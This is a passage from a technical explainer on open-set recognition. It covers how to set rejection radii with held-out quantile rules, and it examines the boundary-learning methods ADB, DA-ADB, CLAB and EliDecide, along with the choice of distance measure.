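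The other reason is that training pulls examples of the same class together. A large network can do this partly by memorising individual training examples. Their distances to the centre then shrink more than those of new examples, and no simple formula corrects for this.

The usual remedy is to measure the distances on held-out examples, which are known examples not used to train the network or compute the centres.

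### The held-out quantile rule

Held-out examples also make an exact guarantee possible. Suppose a developer has $n$ held-out examples of a class and is willing to reject a share $\alpha$ of its future members. The rule sorts the held-out distances and sets the radius to the $k$-th smallest, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. A new member of the class then falls within the radius with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever the shape of the distribution.

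The proof relies on exchangeability, the assumption that every ordering of the held-out examples and the new one is equally likely. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy it. If there are no ties, the new distance is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. It is within the radius if its rank is at most $k$. This has probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$ by the choice of $k$.

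If the ten distances in the example came from held-out messages, guaranteeing a 90% chance that the next message falls within the radius would require $k = \lceil 9.9 \rceil = 10$, which gives a radius of 4.0. The radius of 1.8 contains 90% of the ten messages but guarantees only a 9/11 chance, or about 82%, of containing the next one.

A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 held-out examples. With 18, $k$ would be 19, but there is no nineteenth distance. A 99% guarantee needs at least 99 examples. The OOS data include 3,000 validation messages, about 20 for each of the 150 intents, which is just enough to set a 95% radius for each class.

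Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) study the same rule as a p-value in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*. Adapted to distances, the p-value is one plus the number of held-out distances at least as large as the new one, divided by $n+1$. In the example, an input at distance 2.0 gets $(1+1)/11 = 0.18$, and one at 4.5 gets $1/11 = 0.09$. Rejecting whenever the p-value is at most 0.1 gives the same radius of 4.0.

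The rule also keeps the rejection rate for known inputs from falling far below the target. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) shows that, with continuous scores, the probability of rejecting a known input is at most the target $\alpha$ and at least $\lfloor \alpha(n+1) \rfloor/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of held-out examples and the brackets mean rounding down. With 50 held-out examples and a target of 5%, this probability is between 3.9% and 5%.

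However, the guarantee is an average over all the held-out sets a developer might have drawn. Bates and colleagues warn that a developer with an unlucky set can get too many false rejections for as long as the system runs. With 19 examples and a 95% target, the radius is the largest of the 19 distances. This radius has a $0.95^{19}$, or 38%, chance of covering less than 95% of the class, and a 14% chance of covering less than 90%. It takes 59 examples to be 95% confident that the largest distance covers at least 95% of the class. Bates and colleagues also construct p-values that remain valid for a chosen share of held-out sets, but these may catch fewer outliers.

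Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, likewise call quantiles noisy when a class has fewer than about 50 validation examples. In their illustration, which uses synthetic data with 30 examples per class and a 99% coverage target, the threshold was 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding a safety margin for sampling error raised it to 1, which accepts everything.

### An electronic nose with a 95th-percentile threshold

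Siwek, Grzywacz and Tran (2026), in *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles*, set one threshold for all classes, at the 95th percentile of the rejection scores of held-out known examples. They used an electronic nose, an array of gas sensors, to classify acorns as infected with one of five root pathogens or as uninfected controls, and left out each pathogen in turn as the unknown class. A small network compressed the 14 sensor values of each reading into five features, and the rejection score was the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest centre.

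The system rejected 5.2% of the known test readings, close to the intended 5%, and 87.3% of the readings from unknown pathogens. With a shared threshold, the 5% applies to the known classes together. If five known classes are equally common, the threshold could reject a quarter of the readings from one class and none from the other four.

The 5.2% was also measured under favourable conditions. Each class had 330 readings from only 15 jars, and the data file doesn't record which jar each reading came from, so readings from the same jar could have been used for training, setting the threshold and testing. Siwek and colleagues therefore caution against treating the results as an estimate for newly grown cultures.

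New conditions can break exchangeability, because the held-out examples no longer resemble the system's inputs in use. Siwek and colleagues also tested their distance score on a public set of gas measurements collected over 36 months, holding out one recording period at a time. The score's AUROC was 0.63, compared with 0.97 on the acorns. They suggest that sensor drift may have moved the readings relative to the centres, but the gases and the network also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate drift. With an AUROC of 0.63, no radius would separate known from unknown readings well.

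### Why coverage doesn't limit false acceptance

All these rules control how many known inputs the classifier rejects, but they don't limit how many unknown inputs it accepts, because they don't use the distances of unknown inputs. With a radius of 1.8, the classifier accepts every example of an unknown class if they all lie 1.2 from the centre, and rejects every example if they all lie 10 from every centre, even though the held-out distances are the same in both cases.

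*Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026), which covers the theory behind the held-out rule, allows each outlier to come from a different, arbitrary distribution. The assumptions concern only the known examples, so the coverage guarantee holds even if every outlier falls inside the ball.

Two scores with the same false rejection rate can accept very different shares of unknown examples. In the electronic nose study, Siwek and colleagues also set a 5% threshold on a score computed from the same network's logits. Both this score and the distance score rejected 5.2% of the known readings, but the logit score accepted 82.8% of the unknown ones, while the distance score accepted 12.7%.

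A bound on false acceptance needs an assumption about the unknowns. Sharma and Mourya prove a bound that shrinks exponentially as the number of feature dimensions grows, assuming that the feature vectors of unknown inputs point in all directions about equally often. They acknowledge that trained features may instead line up with the class centres, in which case the bound has an added error term that can be large.

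### The best coverage depends on how common unknowns are

If known examples can't settle the radius, the question is how much the choice matters. Zou and colleagues tested this on the OOS intents. They trained a network to form compact classes and set each radius to cover a chosen fraction of the class's training examples. With a quarter, half and three quarters of the intents known, macro F1 averaged over five runs was:

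| Coverage of training examples | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 72.29 | 71.62 | 72.70 |
| 0.9 | 79.25 | 79.13 | 80.24 |
| 0.95 | 82.24 | 83.17 | 84.89 |
| 0.975 | **83.20** | 85.05 | 87.04 |
| 0.9875 | 82.49 | 86.00 | 88.25 |
| 1.0 | 80.07 | **86.64** | **89.28** |

The best coverage was 0.975 with a quarter of the intents known and 1.0 in the other two settings. With about 100 training messages per intent, raising coverage from 0.975 to 1.0 adds only the three most distant messages of each class. Including them lowered the score by 3.1 points in the first setting and raised it by 2.2 in the last.

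The best coverage values are all high, and a coverage of 0.9 was several points worse throughout. A likely reason is that Zou and colleagues measured coverage on training examples. New messages tend to lie farther from the centre, so a radius that contains 90% of the training messages probably contains a smaller share of the test messages.

Counting the errors helps explain the shift from 0.975 to 1.0. Suppose that enlarging the radius recovers another 2.5% of the known messages and lets in another 2% of the unknown ones. With 1,000 known and 3,000 unknown messages, the larger radius recovers 25 known messages but wrongly accepts 60 unknown ones. With 3,000 known and 1,000 unknown messages, it recovers 75 and wrongly accepts 20. The smaller radius therefore makes fewer errors in the first case and the larger radius makes fewer in the second, even though the distances are the same.

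More generally, let $\pi$ be the share of inputs that are unknown, $F_K(r)$ the share of known inputs within radius $r$, and $F_U(r)$ the share of unknown inputs within it. If a false rejection costs $c_R$ and a false acceptance costs $c_A$, the expected cost per input is

$$(1-\pi)\,c_R\,\bigl(1 - F_K(r)\bigr) + \pi\,c_A\,F_U(r)$$

This leaves out confusion between known classes. Held-out examples provide only an estimate of $F_K$. A larger $\pi$ or $c_A$ favours a smaller radius. If wrongly blocking a card is much worse than passing a message to staff, the banking assistant should use smaller balls than those that minimise the number of errors.

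Like a simple error count, macro F1 penalizes false acceptances, because each unknown message that the classifier accepts lowers the precision of the intent assigned to it. When only a quarter of the intents are known, there are many unknown messages for each known intent, so false acceptances lower the score more.

The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, because changing the share of known intents also changes the number of balls and the data used to train the network. Zou and colleagues conclude that no fixed coverage is best in every setting and that radii should adapt during training. Their learned ellipsoids scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher than the best ball in each setting. Still, a fixed coverage of 0.9875 stayed within about one point of the best ball in all three settings. Not knowing the mix therefore made only a modest difference on these data, although that coverage was found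 using the test scores.

### Using some known classes as stand-ins for unknown ones

Developers can estimate false acceptance by leaving out some known classes and treating them as unknown, as Bendale and Boult did to set the threshold of NNO. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (Pilarek, Musialek and Górska, 2026) applies this idea to identifying people by the veins in their fingers, wrists and hands. For each enrolled identity, the system stores a centre computed from its images. It accepts a new image if the cosine similarity $s$ between the image's vector and the nearest centre reaches a threshold. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. All vectors here have length one, so the squared distance is $2 - 2s$, and a minimum similarity of 0.7 is the same as a radius of 0.77 shared by all classes.

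Pilarek and colleagues choose the threshold using a validation set that contains enrolled identities and pseudo-unknowns, which are identities they leave out of enrolment. They try a range of thresholds and describe two ways to pick one. The first is to maximise AUROC or OSCR, but this can't single out a threshold if they mean the areas under the curves. The second is to limit the false acceptance rate on the pseudo-unknowns. If the limit is 1%, the developer picks the most lenient threshold that accepts no more than 1% of them.

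Their results don't show how well the chosen threshold works on truly unknown people. Accuracy depends on the threshold, but the reported accuracies are unreliable. The same four pairs of accuracy and running time appear in tables that compare networks, datasets and feature sizes, so at least some of these entries must be copying errors. The AUROC of 0.997 on the largest finger-vein dataset shows that the similarities rank known and unknown fingers very well, but AUROC doesn't depend on the chosen threshold.

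Pseudo-unknowns are most useful when they resemble the unknowns the system will encounter. This resemblance is plausible in vein recognition, where an unknown person is just another person, as long as the network hasn't trained on the pseudo-unknowns and learned to separate them. It is less plausible for the banking assistant. Holding out "lost card" lets its developers estimate how often the assistant accepts other banking requests, but not how it will treat a request to sponsor a school fair.

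## Learning the boundary by gradient descent

A developer can set the radii by gradient descent instead of fixing the coverage in advance. This requires a loss, a number that is higher for worse radii. Gradient descent works out whether a slightly larger radius would raise or lower the loss, moves the radius a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Zhang and colleagues used this method in 2020 for the adaptive decision boundary (ADB), and several later methods change only one part of ADB.

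### How ADB learns a radius

ADB uses BERT, a pre-trained language model that produces a vector for each word or part of a word in a message. ADB averages these vectors and passes the result through one more layer to get a 768-number feature vector. Zhang and colleagues first train this network as an ordinary softmax classifier on the known intents, updating only the last of BERT's 12 layers and the layers above it. They then take the mean of each class's training feature vectors as its centre. The network and the centres stay fixed from then on, so only the radius of each class is left to learn.

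A radius must be positive, but gradient descent could push it below zero. ADB therefore learns an unrestricted number $\rho_k$ and converts it with the softplus function:

$$r_k = \log\left(1 + e^{\rho_k}\right)$$

A $\rho_k$ of −3 gives a radius of 0.05, 0 gives 0.69 and 3 gives 3.05. When $\rho_k$ is large, the radius is almost equal to it.

Let $d_i$ be the distance from training example $i$ to the centre of its own class $y_i$. An example outside its ball adds $d_i - r_{y_i}$ to the loss, and an example inside adds $r_{y_i} - d_i$. Zhang and colleagues write the two cases separately, but together they are just an absolute value:

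$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left|\, d_i - r_{y_i} \right|$$

The first case is meant to represent the error on known examples, because a ball that is too small rejects them. The second is meant to represent open space risk, because a ball that extends far beyond a known example may also include unknown ones.

If class $k$ has $n_k$ examples, $n_{\text{in}}$ of them inside the ball and $n_{\text{out}}$ outside, the gradient is

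$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \rho_k} = \frac{n_{\text{in}} - n_{\text{out}}}{n_k} \cdot \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\rho_k}}$$

The second factor comes from softplus and is always positive, so the radius shrinks when more examples are inside than outside and grows when more are outside.

### The loss is lowest at the median distance

The gradient is zero only when equal numbers of messages are inside and outside the ball, which happens when the radius is the median distance. In the earlier example, the ten "lost card" messages are at distances of 1.0 to 1.8, in steps of 0.1, and 4.0. Increasing the radius from 1.8 to 1.81 moves the boundary 0.01 closer to the message at 4.0 but 0.01 further from each of the other nine. This raises the loss, so gradient descent shrinks the ball until five messages are inside and five are outside.

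| Radius | Messages inside | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.45 (median) | 5 | 0.46 |
| 1.66 (mean) | 7 | 0.50 |
| 1.8 (90th percentile) | 9 | 0.58 |
| 4.0 (maximum) | 10 | 2.34 |

The median's clear advantage is that outliers barely affect it. Moving the last message from 4.0 to 40 would not change the best radius. But a ball of this size rejects half of the class's own training examples, and probably more than half of its new ones.

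This contradicts what Zhang and colleagues say about their method. They start by requiring every training example to lie within its class's radius, and report that the learned balls surround most of the known examples. In *Learning Discriminative Representations and Decision Boundaries for Open Intent Detection*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2022) keep the same loss and explain that the radius settles where the inside examples' total distance to the boundary equals that of the outside examples. The radius at that point is the examples' mean distance from the centre. At a radius of 1.66, both totals are 2.52, but seven messages are inside and three outside, so the gradient given in the paper would still shrink the ball.

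Weighting the outside examples more heavily would fix the problem. If each counts $w$ times as much as an inside example, the loss is lowest when a share $w/(w+1)$ of the examples is inside, so a weight of 19 puts the radius at the 95th percentile of the distances. As long as the features are fixed and the loss uses only a class's own distances, a developer could get the same radius without gradient descent by sorting the distances and taking that percentile.

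### The reported scores need much larger balls

ADB's published scores are too high for its balls to have median radii. If a class lost half its test examples, its recall would be 50% and its F1 at most 67 out of 100, even with perfect precision. Zhang and colleagues report F1 scores for known classes of 70.9 to 88.6, depending on the dataset and the share of known classes. The highest of these requires an average recall of at least about 80%.

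Under the labelling rule stated in 2020, a message that is inside only a neighbouring class's ball still gets the right label if its own class's centre is nearest. This could explain a small part of the excess. The rule in the 2022 paper checks only the ball of the nearest centre, so it rejects such messages, but ADB's known-class F1 there still reaches 89.0.

Tests of other radii also suggest that the balls are large. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the learned radii by various factors and found that the unscaled radii worked best. A later group found that shrinking ADB's radii by 5% improved the result. If the balls excluded half of a class, enlarging them should have helped, since macro F1 was only about 72 in the coverage experiment on the OOS intents even with 80% of the training examples inside.

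One plausible explanation is dropout, which randomly sets some of a network's internal values to zero during training and is switched off at test time. If it stays on while ADB learns the radii, the training distances include random noise that the test distances don't. Suppose a feature vector has norm 10 and normally lies 4 units from its centre. If dropout zeroes a tenth of its entries and scales up the rest to compensate, the noise adds about 11 to the squared distance, which raises the distance to about 5.2. The median of the training distances, and so the radius, would then be about 5.2. If the distances without dropout are normally distributed around 4 with a standard deviation of 0.6, that radius covers about 98% of them instead of half.

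Early stopping, which ends training once the score on validation data stops improving, is a weaker candidate. It would favour large balls because the validation data contain no unknown classes, but it can only yield radii that occur during training. Zhang and colleagues describe the radii as starting small and growing, and there is no reason to expect radii that grow towards the median to go far past it.

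Neither ADB paper reports the coverage of the learned balls, so the discrepancy remains unexplained. The code is public in thuiar's *TEXTOIR*, a toolkit for open intent detection, so anyone could test the dropout explanation by measuring the coverage with dropout on and off. Until someone does, ADB's scores are evidence that its program works, but not that its loss balances the two kinds of risk as described.

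### DA-ADB changes the features

DA-ADB, the method in the 2022 paper, keeps this loss and trains the network differently. For each training example with feature vector $z$, it finds the distance $d_1$ to the nearest class centre and $d_2$ to the second nearest, and computes

$$\gamma = e^{\,d_2 - d_1}$$

An example at distances 1 and 3 from two centres gets a $\gamma$ of 7.4, while one at distances 2.0 and 2.2, almost midway between the centres, gets 1.2. DA-ADB multiplies $z$ by $\gamma$ and then compresses the length $\ell$ of the result to $\ell^2/(1+\ell^2)$, which is always below 1. If both vectors start with length 1, the easy example ends at length 0.98 and the hard one at 0.60.

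The logit for a class is this length times the cosine of the angle to the class's weight vector, times a constant that Zhang and colleagues set to 4. Hard examples therefore get smaller logits and less confident predictions, so they continue to affect training after easy examples contribute little. The scaling is used only in training, and the centres and radii are computed from the unscaled vectors.

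DA-ADB's gain over ADB is small but reproducible. In the 2022 paper, its macro F1 was higher than ADB's by 1.0 point on BANKING, 0.6 on OOS and 1.7 on StackOverflow, averaged over tests with a quarter, half and three quarters of the classes known. When Zou and colleagues reran both methods, the gains were 0.9, 0.6 and 2.1 points. The two studies share researchers and a software platform, so the second is only partly independent. In both studies, DA-ADB was slightly worse than ADB on OOS with three quarters of the classes known.

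### CLAB adds examples of other classes

ADB sets each radius without looking at what lies around the ball. Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Open Intent Classification with K-center Contrastive Learning and Adjustable Decision Boundary*, object that it therefore can't shrink a ball that has other classes close by. Their method, CLAB, pairs each training example with a random example of another known class, and measures the distance $d^-$ from that example to the first one's centre. It then adds two terms to ADB's loss:

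$$\eta\,\max\bigl(0,\; d^- - (r+e)\bigr) + \eta\,\max\bigl(0,\; (r+s) - d^-\bigr)$$

The first term enlarges the ball if the other class's example is more than $e$ beyond the boundary. The second shrinks the ball if that example is inside it or less than $s$ beyond the boundary. With $s = 0.1$ and $e = 0.5$, an example 0.3 beyond the boundary has no effect.

Setting the gradient to zero shows how much this can change. Let $q_{\text{far}}$ be the share of other-class examples that call for expansion and $q_{\text{near}}$ the share that call for shrinking. The share of the class's own examples inside the ball is then

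$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{2}\,(q_{\text{far}} - q_{\text{near}})$$

Coverage can only move between 45% and 55% when $\eta = 0.1$, the setting Zou and colleagues used for CLAB, but it could move anywhere from 0 to 100% when $\eta = 1$, the top of the range Liu and colleagues give. Random examples of other classes will mostly be far away, so in practice the new terms probably enlarge most balls, though the stated concern was balls that are too large.

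CLAB also trains the features to form tighter clusters. Liu and colleagues tested the two changes separately, with a quarter of the classes known (macro F1):

| Features | Boundary loss | BANKING | OOS | StackOverflow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ADB | 71.6 | 77.2 | 80.8 |
| Ordinary | CLAB | 73.1 | 78.9 | 83.4 |
| CLAB | ADB | 74.1 | 79.3 | 84.4 |
| CLAB | CLAB | 75.9 | 81.3 | 86.0 |

On this evidence the new loss adds 1.5 to 2.5 points and the new features add slightly more. But the first row matches the scores in the 2020 ADB paper to the last digit, so Liu and colleagues almost certainly copied it instead of running ADB themselves. CLAB's lead over ADB looks very different in the rerun by Zou and colleagues:

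| Dataset | Source | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BANKING | CLAB paper | +4.3 | +2.2 | +2.2 |
| BANKING | rerun | −0.4 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| OOS | CLAB paper | +4.1 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| OOS | rerun | −0.9 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| StackOverflow | CLAB paper | +5.2 | +1.9 | +2.1 |
| StackOverflow | rerun | −6.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 |

In the rerun, CLAB's largest published gains, which came with few known classes, turn into losses. The rerun may be somewhat unfair to CLAB, because it used the same settings for every dataset and two of ADB's creators took part in it. Still, a method whose advantage depends on tuning its settings for each dataset is hard to use when there are no unknown examples to tune on.

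### EliDecide learns an ellipsoid

A ball extends equally far in every direction, but the examples of a class may vary a lot in some directions and little in others. EliDecide, the method that Zou and colleagues propose, gives each class an ellipsoid:

$$E_k = \{\,x : \|A_k(x - \mu_k)\| \le \Delta_k\,\}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the class mean and $\Delta_k$ is the average distance of the training examples from it. Both are fixed, and gradient descent learns only the square matrix $A_k$, which stretches or compresses space before the distance is measured. Suppose $\mu_k$ is the origin, $\Delta_k = 1$, and $A_k$ halves the first coordinate and doubles the second. The ellipsoid reaches 2 units from its centre along the first axis and 0.5 along the second. It accepts (1.5, 0), which $A_k$ maps to (0.75, 0), and rejects (0, 1.5), which $A_k$ maps to (0, 3). A ball with the same centre that accepts the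 first point would also accept the second.

In general, the axes point along the eigenvectors of $A_k^\top A_k$, and an axis with eigenvalue $\lambda$ has a half-length of $\Delta_k/\sqrt{\lambda}$. The axes are always perpendicular, so gradient descent can learn a full matrix without a constraint to keep them that way. If an eigenvalue is zero, the region is infinitely long in that direction. Zou and colleagues require a matrix without zero eigenvalues, but the loss doesn't enforce this. Even a very small eigenvalue can leave the region effectively unbounded in that direction, because EliDecide scales every feature vector to length 1, so no two are more than 2 units apart.

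EliDecide has separate losses for expansion and contraction. Write $R_k(z) = \|A_k(z-\mu_k)\|$ for the transformed distance. A training example of class $k$ contributes

$$\max\bigl(R_k(z) - \Delta_k,\; 0\bigr)$$

which is zero once the example is inside. This removes the pull towards the median, because known examples inside the boundary no longer count as a reason to shrink it. On its own, this loss would be satisfied by any ellipsoid that contains the whole class, however large.

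The pressure to contract comes from pseudo-unknowns, artificial feature vectors that stand in for unknown inputs. EliDecide makes one by mixing three training vectors from different known classes:

$$z' = \lambda_1 z_1 + \lambda_2 z_2 + \lambda_3 z_3$$

The weights are positive and add up to one. They come from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to draw random proportions, with a setting that usually makes one weight much larger than the others. With weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the mixture lies fairly close to an example of the first class, shifted slightly towards the other two. Each pseudo-unknown then contributes to the loss of every class:

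$$\begin{cases} \Delta_k - R_k(z') + \beta & \text{if } R_k(z') < \Delta_k \\ \beta\, e^{\,\Delta_k - R_k(z')} & \text{if } R_k(z') \ge \Delta_k \end{cases}$$

The loss on a pseudo-unknown grows steadily with its depth inside the ellipsoid. Outside, the loss shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, so the boundary keeps moving away from a pseudo-unknown it has already excluded. With $\beta = 0.5$, as in the experiments, the gradient at the boundary is half the gradient inside, and one unit further out it is 0.18 times the gradient inside.

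### What the loss ablation measures

Zou and colleagues tested these losses on OOS by replacing the contraction loss with alternatives and leaving the rest of EliDecide unchanged. For comparison, the last row of the table is calculated for a hypothetical classifier that labels every known message correctly, never rejects anything, and spreads the unknown messages evenly over the known intents.

| Contraction loss | 25% known | 50% known | 75% known |
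|---|---|---|---|
| ADB's | 37.42 | 59.21 | 74.19 |
| CLAB's | 42.49 | 60.67 | 74.53 |
| Pseudo-unknowns, only while inside the boundary | 54.15 | 83.71 | 86.52 |
| EliDecide in full | 84.48 | 88.57 | 90.21 |
| No rejection (calculated) | 32 | 56 | 74 |

The first row gives results for ADB's loss applied to ellipsoids, which is a different problem from the one ADB was designed for. ADB itself, with balls and its own features, scored 79.18, 85.77 and 88.83 in the same paper, so the first row does not show that ADB fails badly with few known classes.

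With one radius per class, ADB's loss is lowest when the radius equals the median distance. A matrix has far more free parameters. Each OOS intent has about 100 training messages in a space of 768 dimensions, so there is generally a matrix that puts all of them exactly on the boundary and makes the loss zero. This doesn't constrain the ellipsoid's size in directions in which the training messages don't vary, so the classifier may accept unknown messages that differ in those directions. The scores are consistent with this explanation, since they are close to those calculated for a classifier that rejects nothing. The calculated scores would be a little higher if the unknown messages were concentrated in a few intents. CLAB's loss gives hardly better results.

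Pseudo-unknowns help in every setting, but which part of the loss matters most depends on the number of known classes. With half the intents known, pseudo-unknowns inside the boundary account for most of the improvement, raising macro F1 from 59 to 84. With a quarter known, they bring macro F1 to only 54, and the term that acts outside the boundary adds the remaining 30 points. Zou and colleagues suggest that this term lets every pseudo-unknown contribute, including the many already outside the boundary.

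EliDecide's lead over the best-tuned balls on the same features is much smaller, at 0.9 to 1.9 points. With a quarter of the intents known, the lead was 1.3 points, but EliDecide's scores had a standard deviation of 2.2 points across five runs, so that lead could easily be chance. The leads with half and three quarters known are more convincing because the standard deviations were 0.8 and 0.3 points.

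Zou and colleagues attribute EliDecide's lead to the shape of the ellipsoid. But the balls' radii came directly from the training distances, without pseudo-unknowns, so the two methods differ in both shape and training. The paper doesn't include a ball trained with EliDecide's losses, which would separate these effects.

The gain is somewhat larger in a comparison that keeps the feature training closer to ADB's. When Zou and colleagues trained EliDecide's features with an ordinary softmax loss, as ADB does, it scored 83.78 with a quarter of the intents known, 4.6 points above ADB. The lead fell to 1.5 points with half known and 0.8 with three quarters. EliDecide still scales its vectors to length 1 and ADB doesn't, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the boundary.

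### Whether mixtures resemble real unknowns

A mixture always lies between known classes, which is a reasonable place to look for some unknown intents. A message about a declined payment, for example, might well fall between "lost card" and "balance". But there is no particular reason to expect a request to sponsor a school fair to fall between known classes. An unknown class can also lie just beyond a known one, on the side facing away from all the others, where no mixture can be.

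Pseudo-unknowns also differ from real feature vectors in length. EliDecide scales every real feature vector to length 1, but a mixture of different vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1. For example, mixing three perpendicular vectors with weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 gives a vector of length 0.82. The published formula doesn't rescale the mixtures, so unless the program does, no message can have the feature vector of a pseudo-unknown.

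The method can work despite both differences, because an ellipsoid can exclude real unknowns even if nothing like them was used to train it. The test of the mixing weights supports this. Results barely changed as the Dirichlet setting went from 0.05, where most mixtures are nearly copies of a single known example, to 10, where the three weights are fairly even. On StackOverflow, results dropped sharply between 10 and 50. Zou and colleagues attribute this to the mixtures gathering in the gaps between classes, too far away to tighten the boundaries. How close pseudo-unknowns are to the known classes seems to matter more than how much they resemble real unknowns.

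Zhang and colleagues had already doubted in 2022 that artificial unknowns follow the same distribution as real ones. They tested a method that mixes pairs of known classes and trains a softmax classifier to recognise the mixtures as one extra class. Its average macro F1 was about 3 points lower than ADB's on BANKING and OOS, and almost 18 points lower on StackOverflow. This is evidence against treating mixtures as examples of an "unknown" class. It is weaker evidence against EliDecide, which uses mixtures only to adjust the boundary around each known class. EliDecide rejects inputs far from all known classes anyway, provided that its ellipsoids stay reasonably small.

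The benchmarks probably overstate the benefit of mixtures. Most of their unknown classes are held-out intents from the same collection, so they share vocabulary and subject matter with the known ones. OOS also includes 1,200 messages that belong to none of its 150 intents, but when a quarter of the intents are known, these messages make up only about a quarter of the unknown test messages. Zou and colleagues don't report separate scores for these messages, so their results don't show whether boundaries tightened with mixtures also reject more distant requests.

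### The cost of a matrix per class

EliDecide learns $768 \times 768 = 589{,}824$ numbers per class, whereas ADB learns one. For all 150 OOS intents, the total is 88 million, compared with roughly 110 million in BERT itself. Storage is manageable, at about 2.4 megabytes per class in ordinary precision. Classifying a message also takes little computation, because EliDecide finds the nearest centre first and then uses only that class's matrix.

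The shortage of data is more serious. Rotating the output of $A_k$ doesn't change the ellipsoid, so its shape depends on only 295,296 independent values. But the 100 training messages of an OOS intent provide just 76,800 numbers, and they vary around their mean in at most 99 of the 768 directions. The examples can't determine how far the ellipsoid should extend in the other 669 or more directions.

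Pseudo-unknowns supply some of the missing information, since they contain differences between classes as well as within them. With 38 known intents there are about 3,800 training vectors to mix, enough in principle to reach every direction. A developer with two intents and 20 messages for each has only 40 vectors, and EliDecide as published can't mix three different classes when there are only two. The experiments don't cover such small datasets or simpler shapes, such as an ellipsoid whose axes line up with the coordinates, which would need only 768 numbers per class.

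## Choosing the distance measure

The same radius can accept an input under one distance measure and reject it under another. Most of the methods described so far use Euclidean distance, the ordinary straight-line distance:

$$d_E(x, \mu) = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \mu_i)^2}$$

Euclidean distance weights all directions equally, so the acceptance region is a ball. Mahalanobis distance scales each direction by the data's spread along it, so the region is an ellipsoid. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two vectors, so the region is a cone.

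### Euclidean and Mahalanobis distance

Suppose a class is centred at the origin of a two-dimensional feature space, with a standard deviation of 2 along x and 0.5 along y. The point (3, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations from the centre, so it could easily belong to the class. The point (0, 2) is four standard deviations away and almost certainly doesn't. If x and y are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis distance is

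$$d_M = \sqrt{\left(\frac{x}{2}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y}{0.5}\right)^2}$$

| Point | Euclidean distance | With a radius of 2.5 | Mahalanobis distance | With a radius of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | rejected | 1.5 | accepted |
| (0, 2) | 2 | accepted | 4 | rejected |

The Mahalanobis region is an ellipse that reaches 6 units from the centre along x and 1.5 along y. If the class is normally distributed, the ellipse covers 98.9% of its examples. A disc with the same coverage has a radius of 5.1 and almost three times the area.

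When features are correlated, the ellipse is tilted. The general formula uses the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair:

$$d_M(x, \mu) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)}$$

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write the square of this distance as a sum over the axes of the ellipsoid:

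$$d_M^2 = \sum_i \frac{\left(u_i^\top (x-\mu)\right)^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Here $u_i$ is the direction of an axis and $\lambda_i$ is the variance along it. The directions with the least variance get the most weight. In the example, a one-unit step from the centre adds 0.25 to the squared distance if it is along x and 4 if it is along y. This weighting helps if unknown inputs differ from known ones in directions where the known ones hardly vary. Janiak and colleagues found an image network for which those directions gave the best detection. The weighting is a weakness when the estimates of the small variances are poor.

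Many papers leave out the square root and still call the result a distance. This changes which inputs the three-sigma rule rejects, but not how inputs rank or which ones a percentile threshold rejects. For a normally distributed class in two dimensions, the mean plus three standard deviations gives a radius of 3.22 if the developer uses distances, as Liu and colleagues did for drones. With squared distances, the threshold is 8, which is a radius of 2.83.

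### Cosine distance and the length of a vector

The cosine of the angle between an input and a class centre is

$$\cos(x, \mu) = \frac{x^\top \mu}{\|x\|\,\|\mu\|}$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of $x$. Cosine distance is one minus this value. If the lost-card centre is at (10, 0) and the classifier requires a cosine of at least 0.95, it accepts everything within about 18 degrees of the x axis. That includes the point (1000, 0), so the region is unlimited again. The measure also depends on where the origin is. A class centred at the origin, like the one in the last example, has no direction to compare with.

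Scaling every vector to length 1 removes the first problem. All inputs then lie on the surface of a sphere, and the cone cuts out a cap of limited size. The rule that converted the vein-recognition thresholds into radii holds for any two such vectors $u$ and $v$:

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2u^\top v = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

Cosine and Euclidean distance therefore put the inputs in the same order.

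The class centres need scaling to unit length as well, because the mean of several different unit vectors is shorter than 1. Suppose an input has a cosine of 0.80 with a centre of length 0.9 and a cosine of 0.85 with a centre of length 0.5. The second centre is closer in angle, but the first is closer in Euclidean distance, with a squared distance of 0.37 compared with 0.40.

Scaling feature vectors to unit length discards their original length, so (0.1, 0) and (1000, 0) both become (1, 0). This removes useful information if the vectors of known and unknown inputs differ in length. Earlier work reported that unknown images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, but Müller and Hein (2025) found in *Mahalanobis++* that this doesn't hold for networks in general.

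### A covariance matrix for each class or one for all

Mahalanobis distance needs an estimate of $\Sigma$. Liu and colleagues estimate a separate matrix for each type of drone. The more common choice in image recognition is one matrix for all classes, which averages the spread of the training examples around their own class centres:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{i \in \text{class } k} (x_i - \mu_k)(x_i - \mu_k)^\top$$

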